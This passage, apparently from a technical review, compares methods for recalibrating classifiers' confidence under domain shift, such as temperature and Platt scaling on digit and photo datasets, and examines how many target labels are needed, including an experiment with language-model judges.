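Dong and colleagues also calibrated their networks with target labels, as a reference for what is attainable. The table compares the results on SVHN with those of the expectation consistency loss, which for all three networks was the best method without target labels.

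| Network | Uncalibrated ECE | Best ECE without target labels | ECE with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 ± 6.2% | 21.5 ± 1.5% | 1.03 ± 0.02% |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 ± 6.4% | 36.8 ± 2.1% | 0.50 ± 0.02% |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 ± 6.3% | 38.4 ± 3.2% | 0.86 ± 0.03% |

The errors in the last column are about as low as can be expected, since sampling noise alone could give even a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 0.8% on the SVHN test set. With target labels, the ECE was higher on USPS, at 1.5% to 2.5%, but this may only be because USPS has fewer test images.

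For this reference, or oracle, Dong and colleagues used the target labels with Soft-ECE, a training loss, so the labels could change the network's weights, and therefore its features and predictions, rather than just a temperature. They report the change in accuracy for their own method but not for the oracle, so some of the oracle's improvement may come from classifying the photographs more accurately. The oracle shows that these network designs can have a low ECE on SVHN, but not that a temperature fitted to the same labels would achieve it.

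Pampari and Ermon kept the network fixed and fitted only the calibrator to target labels, which is closer to what a user with an existing classifier would do. For shifts between USPS and MNIST, Platt scaling left an ECE of 2% to 4%, while temperature scaling left 4% to 14%. Platt scaling is more flexible and can change the predictions, so some of its advantage may come from higher accuracy.

That flexibility requires enough labels. Pampari and Ermon used the standard data splits where these existed, which for digits would mean fitting to 10,000 MNIST or 2,007 USPS images. For Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object, they had only about 730 to 1,330 labelled images per target to fit Platt scaling's 4,290 parameters. The target-fitted temperature had a lower ECE than Platt scaling on 10 of the 12 pairs of styles. From Amazon to DSLR images in Office-31, Platt scaling with target labels raised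 the ECE from 3.8% to 10.5%.

Neither study tests a temperature fitted to labelled SVHN images, but *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test on CIFAR-10 photographs. Heavy noise reduced a network's accuracy on the photographs to 28.9% and raised its ECE to 60.5%, close to the 29.6% and 59.96% that Park and colleagues' MNIST classifier had on SVHN. Fitting one temperature to labelled noisy images by log-likelihood reduced the ECE to 6.2%. The remaining error could be larger on SVHN, because its photographs differ from one another in more ways than images with the same kind of noise.

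### How many labels are enough

Mean confidence can be calculated without labels, so a user who wants to know the calibration gap needs labels only to estimate accuracy. If the true accuracy is $A$ and the user labels $n$ randomly chosen target images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The table gives the margin for an accuracy of 30%, along with the average size of the error.

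| Labelled images | 95% margin | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 320 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1 point |

A hundred labels are more than enough to reveal a gap of 60 points between mean confidence and accuracy. If the mean confidence is 90%, they would place the accuracy roughly between 21% and 39%. Even 16 labels would be enough, because about 5 of the 16 predictions would be right, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time would have less than a one in a million chance of getting so few right. The images must be a random sample, because labelling the clearest photographs first would lead to an overestimate of the accuracy.

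The same labels can correct the gap. Luo and colleagues propose choosing the temperature at which mean confidence equals measured accuracy. This rule left an ECE of 3.6% on the noisy photographs and did better than the log-likelihood fit on 14 of the 15 kinds of distortion they applied to CIFAR-10. Clarte, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) propose a similar rule in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (unrelated to the loss of the same name). They report in the description of their code that it calibrates about as well as temperature scaling.

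With 100 labels, this rule determines the temperature only roughly. If every SVHN image has a margin of 4.35, accuracy estimates of 21%, 30% and 39% give temperatures of 5.0, 3.2 and 2.5. But the mean confidence would usually be within 9 percentage points of the accuracy.

Experiments on other data also suggest that a temperature can be fitted with few labels. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports an ECE of 1.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 5,000 calibration labels and 2.4% with 250. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) studies a model that answers several types of question. Temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 8.9% with 10 labels per type and 7.8% with 320. Platt scaling, which here adjusted only the confidence, overtook it at 40 labels and reached 4.6% with 320.

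A guarantee for each digit requires more labelled images. Han and colleagues use labelled target images to set a separate cut-off for each class. Their formula requires at least 57 labelled images of each digit, or 570 in total, to be 95% certain that, for every one of the ten digits, the prediction sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time. With fewer images of a digit, the procedure has to include that digit in every set.

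### An experiment with sixteen target labels

Afrin and Shihab tested small numbers of target labels on language models acting as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then stated a probability that the other model's answer was correct. The main experiment had eight judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming, with 40 questions per task. Fixed rules, such as running a program's unit tests, decided most of the correct labels.

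They divided each task's questions into groups of 24 and 16. The source-fitted calibrator used 24 labels from a source task, and the target-fitted one used the 16 labels from the target task. They tested both on the target's other 24 questions. Eight judges, eight source tasks and seven targets per source gave 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which calibration worsened the Brier score.

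| Calibrator | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-fitted Platt scaling | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Source-fitted temperature | 24 from the source | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature from seven other tasks | 168 | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Target-fitted Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Target-fitted temperature | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 0.09 |

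The target-fitted temperature had the lowest harm rate, 0.09, and the largest average improvement. Target labels reduced the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling. The difference between 0.34 and 0.09 therefore reflects the change of calibrator as well as the target labels. The 95% interval for the 0.09 rate runs from 0 to 0.24, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the target-fitted temperature does less harm than the source-fitted one. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the experiment with answers from another model, the harm rates were 0.08 for the source-fitted temperature and 0.05 for the target-fitted one.

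Importance weighting failed much as it would between handwriting and street photographs. A classifier could separate the source and target questions almost perfectly, so there was little overlap between them. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights and rescaled all of them, the weights were nearly equal, and weighted Platt scaling performed the same as the unweighted version. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, so a high effective sample size doesn't always mean that the domains overlap.

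The numerical results don't transfer directly to digits. The judges stated their probabilities as text, and a temperature applied to a single probability can't move it from one side of 50% to the other. If a judge is 90% confident but right 30% of the time, no temperature can lower its confidence to match its accuracy. A digit classifier has ten logits, so a higher temperature pulls its confidence towards 10% and can bring it down to 30% on SVHN. The general advantage of a calibrator with few parameters should carry over, because it comes from having few labels.

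### A valid test that rarely rejects

Afrin and Shihab also developed a test for rejecting a calibrator that doesn't suit the target. It starts from the lower bound that compares changes in accuracy and mean confidence, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. Writing $B$ for the bound calculated from the samples, the test rejects a calibrator if

$$B - 4\varepsilon_s - 2\varepsilon_t > \gamma, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

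Here $\gamma$ is the largest acceptable calibration error, $K$ is the number of calibrators being tested, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a mistake, and $n$ is the number of source labels (for $\varepsilon_s$) or target labels (for $\varepsilon_t$).

The test is valid but weak because the allowance covers errors in all the measured averages at once. With six calibrators, 16 labels in each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, each $\varepsilon$ is 0.44 and the total allowance is 2.7. The bound can't exceed 1, so the test can't reject anything. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain and a tolerance of 10 points, it detected only 12.8% of the calibrators that exceeded the tolerance, so a calibrator that passes may still be badly calibrated.

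The test would do better on the uncalibrated MNIST classifier because the gap on SVHN is large, with a bound of 58.3%. With 10,000 labelled MNIST images and a single calibrator, about 60 labelled SVHN images would be enough to show an error above 10%, provided that accuracy in the sample is close to 30%. For the source-fitted temperature of Park and colleagues, the bound is only about 10%, and the allowance for MNIST alone subtracts 6 points, so the test could not prove an error above 4% with any number of SVHN labels. Comparing accuracy with mean confidence directly on SVHN avoids the MNIST allowance, and about 320 labels would usually reveal the 10-point gap.

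### Images with the same confidence but different reliability

A temperature fitted to the target images can match average confidence to accuracy and still be wrong for many of them. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, observe that some images need more confidence and others less, which a single temperature can't provide. They predicted a temperature for each image, which also improved the overall ECE on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet photographs.

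Suppose half the SVHN images show a single clear digit, and the classifier is right on 50% of them, with a logit margin of 4. The other half are crowded with neighbouring digits, and the classifier is right on 10% of them, but with a margin of 8 because of the extra strokes. A temperature of 4.6 makes the mean confidence equal the overall accuracy of 30%. The clear images then have a confidence of 21% and the crowded ones 39%, so the ECE is 29%. No temperature can give the clear images higher confidence than the crowded ones, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps the larger margin larger.

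Histogram binning replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there. It could correct this example because the two groups have different confidences, but it needs labels in every bin. At an accuracy of about 30%, getting a margin of error of 5 points in each of 15 bins would take about 4,800 labels.

If both groups had a margin of 4.35, even histogram binning would give every image a confidence of 30%. Separating the two groups would require information other than confidence, such as features that detect a neighbouring digit. It would also require labelled photographs to learn how those features relate to accuracy.
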